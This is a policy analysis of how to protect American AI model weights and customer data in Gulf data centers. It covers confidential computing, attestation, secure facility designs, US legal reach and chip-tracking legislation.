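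The inspectors would need a way to detect tampering. Seals on the server cases would be cheap, but useful only if someone outside the host's control checked them. Thiergart and colleagues recommend inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. They also want AI chips to protect every part that holds unencrypted data, and suggest that a chip could erase its secrets if it detected an attack. Such protection is some way off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, lists robust protection against physical attack, potentially by states, among the open challenges.

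Better chips could also remove the weakness that TEE.fail exploited. Thiergart and colleagues say that Blackwell GPUs rely on the processor's enclave to isolate their memory and check their code. They want AI chips that do both jobs themselves and decrypt the weights internally, as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does. A fake virtual machine would then receive only encrypted weights. The GPU's own memory would still need protection from probing, and *CloakLM* proposes scattering and shuffling the weights there so they don't sit in one continuous block. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new hardware security features take years to develop, so they will not help with the chips now going to the Gulf.

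Control over who touches the servers could begin sooner. The American tenant could keep its servers in a locked cage, and G42 would supply power and cooling but have no staff inside. Under the draft SL5 standard, two people with the highest level of vetting would have to be present at all times, and anyone without that vetting, including a vendor's repair staff, would need an escort.

A cage would not stop the Emirati state from forcing its way in, but doing so in secret would be hard. American staff could also cut the power, which would soon erase the decrypted weights. If they acted in time, this would partly solve the problem that an operator can freeze a virtual machine before its permission expires. The cage would also create a new weakness, because the staff would become the obvious people to bribe or threaten. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies without government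 help can vet people well enough to counter states.

The cage and the register depend on each other. Without the cage, the host's technicians could attack a listed processor during a repair, and without the register, the host could attack a processor it had bought elsewhere. If both worked, the host would have to corrupt the American staff, find a flaw in the software, tamper with the hardware before it reached the cage, or seize the machines openly.

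Outside inspectors could check that the arrangement was working. The Gulf operators' existing consultants mostly look at access and compliance, but an inspector guarding against the host would also need to open servers without asking the host first. Gekker and colleagues suggest a model from the nuclear industry, where the US regulator keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. They also want research into whether poorly designed assessments create a false sense of security. That is a danger here because an inspector who checked only paperwork could certify a site where someone had already fitted a device.

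Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion about agreements between states. Every verification tool is imperfect, so governments often have to combine several with different weaknesses. They think states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, but the state sending the chips would still have to make a political decision that it can tolerate the risk of misuse.

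These measures matter most for deterrence. In the earlier example of a chip cutoff, theft was no longer worthwhile for the UAE once the chance of detection passed 10%. An enclave alone might not raise the chance above 10%, but a register, a cage and independent inspectors plausibly could. Nobody has tested such a combination against a host state.

### Where the condition falls on RAND's scale

RAND defines each of its five levels by the kind of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop, and gives benchmark measures for each. The table shows a few of these measures.

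| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Examples from RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, standard cloud data centers |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
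| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND first includes confidential computing at SL4, but turning on Nvidia's protection would not meet RAND's version of it. RAND wants the enclave to include protection against physical attacks, which the chip makers still exclude. RAND also says the key must never leave the enclave, which is hard to reconcile with Americans holding the keys.

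SL4 also sets demanding requirements for the building and the people in it. Guards and digital systems would have to prevent any one or two people from reaching the servers without further approval. The developer's hardware would need at least its own room. Each of the four layers must hold even if the other three fail, and an enclave is at most one of those layers.

A Gulf site with ordinary commercial security and enclaves would therefore reach SL3 at best, with part of one measure from SL4. A register, a cage and strict output limits could bring it closer to SL4 against China. They would not give it a meaningful SL4 rating against the UAE, because RAND's levels mostly assume that the attacker does not govern the site. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system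 could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The US government also has no official security standard that a license could cite. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, analyzes threats and gaps but offers only basic recommendations. The draft SL5 standard is more specific, but it covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. IFP lists five areas that need work before developers could reach SL5: hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. A license condition that mentions only enclaves would address only part of the hardware and software work.

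### RAND's design for secure inference

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". By August 2026, it had a design that it says builders could start on with proven technology, as long as the site only runs trained models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) describes buildings made only for this purpose, whereas the usual method is to add controls to a general data center.

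The design divides the system into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, control some of the traffic. Information that has to cross between parts follows a protocol that engineers have checked with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification. Each component has only the features it needs, so there is less to attack and prove correct.

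A similar exercise shows what an operator would have to give up. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) planned an AI data center that could withstand a state attacker. They started with the steps the work required and removed every feature they could. Their design had fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, tight limits on what could enter the building and very few people on site. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside", which is close to the critics' view of enclaves.

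RAND accepts that its design is unsuitable for general use because it limits connectivity, fixes the software and restricts physical access. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. OpenAI would struggle to run a popular chatbot under these restrictions, and the fixed software would inconvenience a developer that releases new models every few months.

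A more basic problem with building on foreign soil is that the design needs an owner who can keep people out. In Abu Dhabi, the government that the building was meant to be secure against would control the police, the roads and the power supply, and could watch the construction. Diodes and proofs would still protect against intruders on the network, and a small staff would leave few people for an attacker to recruit, but these measures would not stop a host state from sending in soldiers.

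It is also too late to include a secure building in the first phase of the campus. Thiergart and colleagues say that builders have to plan secure facilities years ahead and cannot add the features they need at short notice, and G42's first two buildings are already complete. Later phases could include a secure building from the start, if G42 agreed to give up control of it. An American military base in the Gulf would suit RAND's design better, for a small number of government users.

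## Why is confidential computing also offered to host states as protection from Washington?

The Gulf proposals would use enclaves to protect an American model from an Emirati or Saudi operator. American think tanks and cloud companies also recommend enclaves to foreign governments, to keep a ministry's records from the American company that processes them, and therefore from US authorities who might order the company to hand them over. Enclaves are useful against ordinary legal demands for data, but they do not stop Washington from cutting off the service, and they offer much weaker protection if Washington uses its legal power against the chipmakers.

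### What US law can reach

Much of the worry concerns the CLOUD Act, which became law in March 2018. According to Inside Privacy, US orders to technology companies under the Act cover data in a company's "possession, custody, or control" wherever the company stores it. If a Saudi ministry kept files on an American cloud company's server in Riyadh, a US order could reach them. The US Department of Justice says the Act gave investigators no new powers and only restored the rule that applied before a 2016 court decision involving Microsoft.

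US intelligence agencies have a separate power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. They do not need an individual court order to use it, according to Mondaq, because a special court approves the program as a whole. In 2024, Congress greatly widened the range of companies that must cooperate, datenrecht.ch reports.

Legal scholars at the University of Cologne examined these powers for the German interior ministry. According to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*, they concluded that the reach of the powers depends on who controls the data, regardless of where it is stored. A German subsidiary must comply if its American parent has ultimate control, and even a wholly European company may come under US jurisdiction if it has relevant business in the United States.

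BIS has told G42 to become a US company by April 2027 or apply to keep its license-free access to chips. If it becomes a US company, then by the same reasoning, Emirati government data on its machines will probably be subject to the CLOUD Act too.

Encryption limits what a company can hand over. According to JD Supra, the Justice Department calls the Act "encryption neutral". HSF Kramer (2019) reports that the department has acknowledged that the Act does not solve the problem encryption poses for investigators. A cloud company with only encrypted files and no key would presumably comply by handing over the files still encrypted.

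The Cologne scholars are less sure that this would be enough. US procedure can require a company to keep relevant information even before a case begins. A company that often receives such orders and locks itself out of its customers' data could face fines or criminal penalties.

Those penalties might push the company to redesign its service so that it could read customers' data in future, though they would not decrypt anything themselves. Attestation would help the customer because the redesigned program would have a new fingerprint, and a ministry that held its own key could refuse to release the key to that program.

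### What American think tanks and cloud companies offer

IFP treats these fears as an obstacle to selling American AI. Only 33 countries had any public cloud AI computing within their borders in mid-2025, so IFP recommends building American-run data centers inside the customer's country, with confidential computing for governments that want a stronger guarantee. The government's data would stay private, but the American company would still monitor overall use and decide how much computing to provide. The customer would also remain dependent because its access could be revoked, which IFP counts among the security advantages of American-run clouds.

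Chinese companies sell a competing product: "all-in-one" machines that combine hardware, software and open models. They market these as private clouds that keep a customer's work encrypted and on its own premises. Huawei and iFlytek advertise one to nearly 70 countries, though IFP says it is unclear whether they have sold any outside China.

CNAS made a similar case in April 2026. It says governments face Chinese hacking but also fear American legal access and "kill switches" that would let US companies shut their systems down. CNAS thinks these fears about the US may be overblown but that verbal assurances will not settle them. It recommends confidential computing only for the most sensitive work, partly because of the extra cost, and warns that keeping all data in one country is fragile. When Iran struck AWS in March, the UAE's data-residency rules limited the use of backups abroad. Encryption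 could ease the conflict between data residency and foreign backups, because a backup in Europe would be unreadable without a key held in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE's rules would have to allow such backups.

By April 2026, at least two American cloud companies were selling confidential computing from data centers in Brazil, India, South Africa and other countries, according to CNAS. But these services may not shut the cloud company out. In *SoK* (2025), Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues examined the major public clouds and found that every provider kept control of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust. Some also intervened in the attestation process.

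Part of the problem is that the cloud company usually supplies the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says that customers often cannot inspect or change this firmware. A rogue administrator might be able to insert altered code. Some governments have stricter requirements. The German certification body gematik requires enclaves for electronic patient records, and the companies running the infrastructure must have no technical means of reaching the keys.

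### Data embassies

Saudi Arabia is trying to reassure foreign customers through law. Reed Smith defines a data embassy as a data center located in one country but under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first one in 2017. Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018, and the UAE has made agreements with France and Italy.

The Saudi version is a draft called the Global AI Hub Law. It would make operators of foreign computer systems in the kingdom answer only to the laws of their home countries and bar the Saudi state from intruding, according to Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) reports that a public consultation ended in May 2025 but the draft was still under review in June 2026.

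For an American developer, embassy status would add a legal barrier to the enclave's technical one. But that legal protection would come from the same state the developer fears. Stephen Beard, a property dealmaker in Dubai, called the Saudi law "optically a fantastic move" but asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" Pinsent Masons notes that the Saudi Council of Ministers could end an arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if the two countries broke off diplomatic relations. The law's protections would then last another 120 days so that customers could move their data.

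A data embassy would not protect the Saudi government's own records from Washington. Saudi records might even be more exposed in an American company's data center in Riyadh if only American law applied there. European regulators can forbid a company to send data to foreign authorities, but Saudi regulators would have given up that power over the embassy. A ministry that wanted to use an American company and keep its records private would need an encryption key the company did not have.

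### Two secrets in one enclave

Suppose the Saudi health ministry wants an American frontier model to summarize patient records on a server in Riyadh, which an American cloud company runs. The developer wants to protect its weights, and the ministry wants to protect the records. One enclave could do both:

1. The developer and the ministry inspect the whole program, including the startup firmware, and record its fingerprint.
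2. The enclave starts, creates a temporary key pair, and includes the public key in its attestation.
3. The developer's key service in the United States checks the attestation and sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
4. The ministry's key service in Riyadh makes its own check and sends the key to the records in the same way.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and the records, runs the model, and encrypts the summary for the ministry.

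| | Weights | Patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | The developer, in the United States | The ministry, in Riyadh |
| Who must not read them | The ministry, the Saudi state, the cloud company | The developer, the cloud company, the US government |
| What the owner must trust | The program and the chip makers | The program and the chip makers |
| Greatest remaining danger | The Saudi state opens the server | Washington puts pressure on a chip maker |

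Neither side receives the other's key, but the arrangement protects both secrets only if neither side can change the program alone. Otherwise, the developer might add a log of the ministry's requests, or the ministry might add a way to copy out the weights. Every update would therefore need approval from both, which could delay the fix when the developer finds a security hole. The usual cloud product would also fail at the first step if the cloud company did not let customers inspect its firmware.

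The problem is harder if the developer insists on seeing how customers use the model. Anthropic requires customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the health ministry sent a million requests a day to an American developer on such terms, the developer would hold 30 million of them at any time. US authorities could demand them under the CLOUD Act, even if the cloud company had never seen any of them.

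The developer could instead put its safety checks inside the enclave. A second program would examine each request, block the dangerous ones, and report only how many it had blocked. That would protect the records, but the developer's staff could not investigate a suspicious request without reading it. If the program wrongly flagged one request in a thousand and staff read every flagged request, they would see about 1,000 harmless medical requests a day. The ministry could review the flagged requests itself, but that would not help if the developer suspected the ministry of misusing the model.

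### Washington's power over the chip makers

The ministry also has to trust the chip maker that certifies the hardware. If Washington could make that company certify a fake processor or sign firmware with a back door, it could use the false attestation to get the key to the ministry's records. It could get the encrypted records from the American cloud company with an ordinary legal order.

There is no public evidence that Washington has forced a chipmaker to undermine confidential computing, and it is unclear whether US law would allow it. But ANSSI lists physical attacks, chip manufacturers and attackers powerful enough to coerce them among the threats that the technology does not cover. Confidential computing is therefore not designed to stop the developer's most dangerous opponent, who can open the server, or the ministry's, which has authority over Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

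ANSSI's advice is stricter than CNAS's or IFP's. It recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defense, but tells customers who think the cloud company might attack them not to rely on this technology. It advises those customers to find a company they trust or use their own hardware in a building they control. ANSSI also concludes that confidential computing alone cannot satisfy the section of its SecNumCloud standard on protection from non-European law.

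A ministry could reduce its exposure by keeping its own keys, but it would need to run the key service itself or hire a separate company to do so. In "bring your own key" products, the customer supplies the key but the cloud company uses it, so the customer still has to trust that company, as ANSSI points out. A separate key service would make the system depend on two sets of infrastructure and the connection between them, and a failure in any of them could stop it.

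The ministry, or a company in a third country, could also check the attestations independently. The check would then no longer depend on the cloud company, but it would still depend on the chip maker. Eisoldt and colleagues report that the signatures on Intel's reports trace back to an Intel certificate authority, and those on AMD's reports to a master key that AMD keeps private. A European verifier would therefore still rely on an American company to confirm that a processor was genuine.

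A register of approved processors, like the one that would help protect the weights, could catch a fake processor because the fake would not be listed. The ministry would have to choose signing keys that identify a particular chip. AMD offers these, but it also offers keys that identify only the cloud company, so that customers' work can move between the company's machines. The register would not stop a back door in an official firmware update to a listed processor. The ministry could delay each update until its experts had examined it, but the delay might leave the server with a known security hole.

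The ministry could follow ANSSI's advice and put the server in its own building. That would make it much harder for the cloud company to attack the hardware, but it would also put the developer's weights in a building that the Saudi state controls completely. A developer might accept this for an older model. For its newest model, this arrangement would protect the ministry best but would be close to the one that most worries American officials.

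### What encryption cannot do about a cutoff

Even perfect encryption would not keep the model available. Eisoldt and colleagues leave availability out of their analysis because whoever runs the machine can, by design, always stop it. A joint statement by ANSSI and its German counterpart (2025) lists availability and control of infrastructure, as well as confidentiality, as risks of foreign technology.

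The June 2026 cutoff showed how quickly a US order can end access to AI models. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Alvarez & Marsal explains that Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day.

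Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Customers who had followed every rule still lost access. Anthropic restored Fable 5 about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That would be a long interruption for a hospital system that had come to depend on the model.

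Keeping the keys to the weights in the United States would give Washington another way to cut off access to the model. The cutoff would take effect when the current permission to run the model expired, so the developer would want short permissions and the ministry would want long ones. If permissions lasted six hours, a seized server should soon become useless, but the hospitals would lose the model the same day. A 90-day permission would give the ministry up to three months to find a replacement, but a hostile host could keep using a seized server during that time. The longer permission would help the ministry only if someone other than an American cloud company ran the machines, because Washington could order an American company to switch them off.

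If the ministry held its own key and a copy of its records outside the American company's control, it could at least move to another model. CNAS suggests American open-weight models for countries that do not want to depend on access to American servers. These models may be less capable than the best closed ones, but Washington cannot take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. The ministry could keep one on its own hardware as a backup.

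### Checking use without reading the data

The better an enclave hides a customer's work, the harder it is to check what the customer is doing. Alvarez & Marsal wants export policy to cover how people use chips as well as the sale of them. It warns that reading customers' inputs and outputs would conflict with their confidentiality and with data-protection laws, including the Gulf's data-residency rules. A cloud company that uses an enclave must still control access and check use.

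How serious the conflict is depends on what Washington wants to know. The November 2026 rule on remote access is mainly about who the customer is and how much computing it gets. A cloud company can check ownership records and count GPUs without reading anything inside an enclave. IFP's proposed measures of the Exports Program's success would likewise use coarse, combined figures that companies already collect, such as an annual report that a data center was 70 to 80% busy. These figures would show whether the data center was being used, but not what for.

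Finding out what a customer is doing is harder. The program's fingerprint and the log of key releases can expose some kinds of training, but neither would reveal whether someone was using the model to summarize medical records or plan a cyberattack. A safety program inside the enclave might reveal this, but only if the developer and the customer both trusted it and it was accurate enough that staff rarely had to read the requests.

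Even an honest customer may not know who ultimately uses the service. Alvarez & Marsal calls this "vicarious use". The health ministry might offer the model to hospitals, whose contractors might then use it for their own clients. The cloud company would see one approved customer with a plausible amount of traffic. The ministry could require each hospital to identify its users and let an outside auditor inspect the list without opening any patient records. But Washington would then depend on the ministry to keep the list honestly.

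## Why do chip makers and host states resist hardware controls required by Washington?

Chip makers have publicly resisted hardware controls, especially switches that would let someone else turn a chip off. American analysts, politicians and companies expect the Gulf states to resist too, but no Emirati or Saudi official appears to have publicly refused a hardware control. Most of the objections are to controls other than confidential computing, though some would apply to it if Washington made it compulsory and decided who could check the hardware.

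### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia made its fullest public argument while China was questioning it about the H20, a chip it designed for Chinese data centers to comply with US export controls. China's internet regulator summoned the company in the summer of 2025 over "backdoor security risks", according to a New York Times report cited in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*. The regulator was also worried about "tracking and positioning", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor.

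Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company published in English and Chinese. He told Beijing that Nvidia's chips contained none of these features, and told Washington that it should not require them.

Reber mainly argues that hackers could find and use any switch Washington built in. He prefers several layers of protection, so that no single flaw can shut down a whole system. Nvidia's GPUs also run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, so a switch triggered by mistake could do harm far outside AI. He cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It offered strong encryption, but the government could decrypt messages using stored copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users lost confidence because the government had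 access at all.

Reber does not object to software that customers choose to install, such as monitoring tools. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

The argument is strong against secret switches, but Congress was debating controls that everyone would know about. A public control can still be a single point of failure, but it wouldn't deceive anyone. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since it was trying to sell chips to China, which already suspected it. China's reaction is a poor guide to Abu Dhabi's, because China is Washington's main rival and wants its companies to use Chinese chips.

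### From optional software to a requirement

In December 2025, four months after Reber's statement, Nvidia announced monitoring software that data center operators could choose to install. The software could read information from the GPUs but not change how they worked. Wccftech reports that, according to the company, the software could indicate which country a chip was in, and that Nvidia had already demonstrated this in private. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling.

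Nvidia released the software free to all its data center customers in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. A program on the server collects signed measurements from each GPU, and Nvidia's attestation service compares them with the expected values. This check, which comes from Nvidia's confidential-computing technology, runs daily or on demand on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper generation.

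The system estimates a chip's location from server data and the time that messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Because nothing travels faster than light, a quick reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance. A dishonest operator can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. In optical fiber, a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay can cause an error that large. The check could therefore show whether a chip is in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai, but not whether it is in a data center or a government laboratory in the same city.

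On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits using a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs worldwide, about a fifth of what the UAE alone could import in a year under the preliminary deal of May 2025. It is unclear whether Nvidia counts G42 or Humain as neoclouds.

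Nvidia can argue that it has been consistent, because Fleet Intelligence is software and can't switch off a GPU. But some customers will now have to install it, less than a year after Nvidia introduced it as optional. A Gulf buyer could reasonably wonder which other optional features will become compulsory.

Nvidia had come under heavy pressure by then. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes growing US scrutiny of the company's export compliance and of chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia also had less to lose in China, where it had told investors to expect no revenue.

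Martin also interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia. Malaysia is one of five countries that BIS's November rules treat as higher risk for diversion. Rudometkin called the new US rules "another hurdle" and worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approved for GPUs.

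### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025. One sponsor, Bill Foster, is an Illinois Democrat and physicist. In a talk that month, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) described a data center in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection and was empty a week or two later. The bill would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. Manufacturers and distributors would keep a database of chip locations and report any chips that turned up in the wrong place.

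Foster would put a trusted device at a known position inside the data center. The device would send each GPU a random challenge, which the GPU would sign with a secret built into the chip. A reply within 10 microseconds would mean the GPU was within a mile, because light can't make a two-mile round trip in that time. At that speed, the device could check 100,000 GPUs one after another in about a second. Foster thinks a securely managed iPhone could do the job.

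The November 2026 draft of the bill was more flexible. Its tracking mechanism could rely on inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). "Company attestations" presumably means written assurances, not reports signed by hardware. If so, a company might be able to comply without adding anything to its chips.

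The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so Foster's account is the only evidence of the conversation. Still, an Nvidia product now estimates which country a chip is in, which makes it hard to argue that country-level tracking is infeasible.

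Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, supported the bill in a letter to congressional leaders. They argued that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales, and acknowledged that they would benefit, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relaying an NBC report. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former congressman Todd Tiahrt instead called for a defense bill without chip controls.

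By early December, the bill was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach the bill and two other chip bills to the act. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supported all three and wanted every exported chip "tagged".

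The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. It would probably apply to the UAE even though the main buyers there no longer need licenses. Its location checks, like others, would do little to stop someone from copying a model. A very precise check might reveal that someone had moved a server to tamper with it, but the check would cover the GPUs, not the processor that TEE.fail attacked.

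### Four controls that use some of the same parts

The table separates four hardware controls that a government might require. People in this debate often talk about them as if they were all the same.

| Control | What it does | Position in December 2026 | Effect on weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Checks where a chip is | Optional for most Nvidia customers; Nvidia plans to require it for some foreign clouds; Congress may require tracking | Little |
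| Remote disabling | Stops a chip from working | Nvidia says its GPUs cannot do this; Foster's 2025 bill called for a study of expiring licenses | Could stop a thief from using seized chips, but not from copying the weights |
| Usage limits | Prevents certain work, such as very large training runs | Policy proposals | Little |
| Attestation for confidential computing | Shows a distant party what the hardware is running before that party sends a key | On sale; the customer switches it on | Protects well against remote intruders, much less against the host state |

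The confusion is understandable because these controls can share components. A GPU needs a built-in secret to sign a location reply or an attestation. An expiring license needs a secure startup process that the operator cannot bypass, and Foster notes that Nvidia has worked hard on this for confidential computing. Under the system he describes, a chip would check its license, which might last six months, against a trusted clock at each startup and would not run if the license had expired. If the chip checked only at startup, it could keep working past the expiry date as long as it was never restarted.

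Attestation alone does not give anyone control over the chip. If a server in Abu Dhabi failed the American check, G42 could still run an Emirati model on it.

### Which objections would apply to compulsory enclaves?

Nvidia's complaint about secret backdoors would not apply to a design that lets the host read the enclave's program before it runs. The Clipper Chip scheme, which gave the government access to other people's messages, is also a poor comparison as long as the developer holds the key to its own weights. The comparison would be fairer if a US agency held that key, and much fairer if the rule also made Gulf ministries give the United States the keys to their records.

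If one American service released the keys for the whole Gulf, it would be a single point of failure. An attack on it could stop every server there from loading a model, and if permissions expired, models already running would soon stop too. Using several services in different American cities would make such an outage less likely, but would give thieves more places to steal the keys.

Nvidia's emphasis on customer consent is harder to apply because there are two customers. G42 probably owns the chips in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI will use them. OpenAI might want the enclave for its own reasons, but G42 would lose the ability to look inside its own machines. A legal duty on the American developer would at least leave G42 free to refuse the contract.

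A renewable key would also work as a kill switch for the model, though not for the chip. The difference matters a lot to G42, which could sell the computing to someone else, but much less to customers who rely on that model.

The choice of verifier could be the most sensitive part for a host state. Nvidia already lets customers run their own verifier, and a rule that recognized only an American one would take that option away. Discussing a similar problem with chip licenses, Foster said that scientists he knew who had worked in Europe, Asia and the United States distrusted the US government more than he would ever have believed. He suggested dividing the power to issue licenses among six countries, so that any four could grant one.

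Foster's scheme would be poorly suited to model weights. Any four countries could together obtain the key to an American company's model, and Washington could block a release only if two other countries also refused. A smaller concession would be to let the host state choose a second verifier. The American service would send a key only if both verifiers approved the server. The host could then confirm that Washington was applying the agreed rules without holding any part of the key.

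Fleet Intelligence makes the host state's suspicion more reasonable, because the attestation technology that Nvidia built to protect customers' secrets will now also help produce evidence for a US regulator. A license that required enclaves would need to define what BIS could see. BIS would need to know that a server had passed its checks, but not how busy it was or which ministry was using it.

### What the Gulf states have accepted

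Emirati companies have made major concessions to Washington. G42 removed Huawei's equipment and built its own monitoring system to get American chips. It has also announced another system to show American partners where the chips are.

Emirati statements since the July rule have been positive. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Core42, one of the two Emirati companies that can now receive chips without a license, welcomed the decision on security grounds. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed commentary he called "inaccurate". Core42 had an obvious interest in defending the rule. The rule sets no security standard for data centers, so any improvement would have to come from the companies' own controls or closer cooperation between the governments.

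In October, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, spoke of continued investment and security agreements and called the partnership "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*, 2026). In November, the UAE, Qatar and Israel deepened their AI cooperation with the United States, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). These events don't show that Abu Dhabi would accept American-held keys, but they suggest it isn't about to leave the partnership over security conditions.

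There is less evidence about Saudi Arabia's position. Washington made Humain's 2025 approval conditional on security and reporting requirements, and the company has kept pursuing American chips since. Neither Humain nor the Saudi government appears to have taken a public position on location checks, enclaves or foreign-held keys. Their silence is weak evidence of their views, because Washington has not publicly asked for enclaves or keys, and a government that disliked the idea would probably object in private first.

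The case that host states will resist therefore depends on more general evidence. IFP argues that most countries want "American technology, but not American dependency", and that many could see Washington's efforts to build long-term partnerships as coercive. But the undecided countries it names, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, are not in the Gulf. Foster's impression came from scientists, not Gulf officials, and Nvidia, which warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", did not want to build them. The best reason to expect Gulf resistance may be the June 2026 order that cut off two Anthropic models, since it gave every foreign customer an example of the risk of depending on American technology.

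### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

If American conditions became too burdensome, Gulf states could in theory buy Chinese chips. Huawei already sells AI cloud services in the region, and a system free of American control would appeal to a government worried about being cut off.

But Huawei would struggle to supply a replacement for the Abu Dhabi campus. IFP judges that China lags far behind the United States in large-scale chip deployment. American companies made more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States in 2025. IFP thinks China could compete better in smaller markets, by bundling modest numbers of chips with other equipment. The Huawei argument is therefore more persuasive for a country that wants a few hundred chips than for one planning a 5-gigawatt campus.

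Demand inside China also suggests that Chinese chips are not yet good or plentiful enough. Nvidia made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from its less advanced chips, according to Faisal. Sputnik reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China. Buyers would hardly take that risk if Huawei could easily meet their needs. A shortage of good chips at home leaves China with fewer to export, and another bill attached to the defense package would also restrict its access to chipmaking machines.

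The argument that controls would push buyers to Huawei is even weaker against confidential computing. The requirement would apply only to American models, and a Gulf state that switched to Huawei's chips would probably lose access to the best of those models. A rule that let Washington disable every chip the state owned would give it more reason to switch. Enclaves need not reduce its computing power much, so the objection would be mainly political.

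G42 could more realistically keep the Nvidia chips and switch to a Chinese or Emirati model whose weights are public, which would require no American key. Washington's condition would still protect the American weights, but an American developer would lose the customer. This drawback would grow if public models came close to matching the best closed ones.

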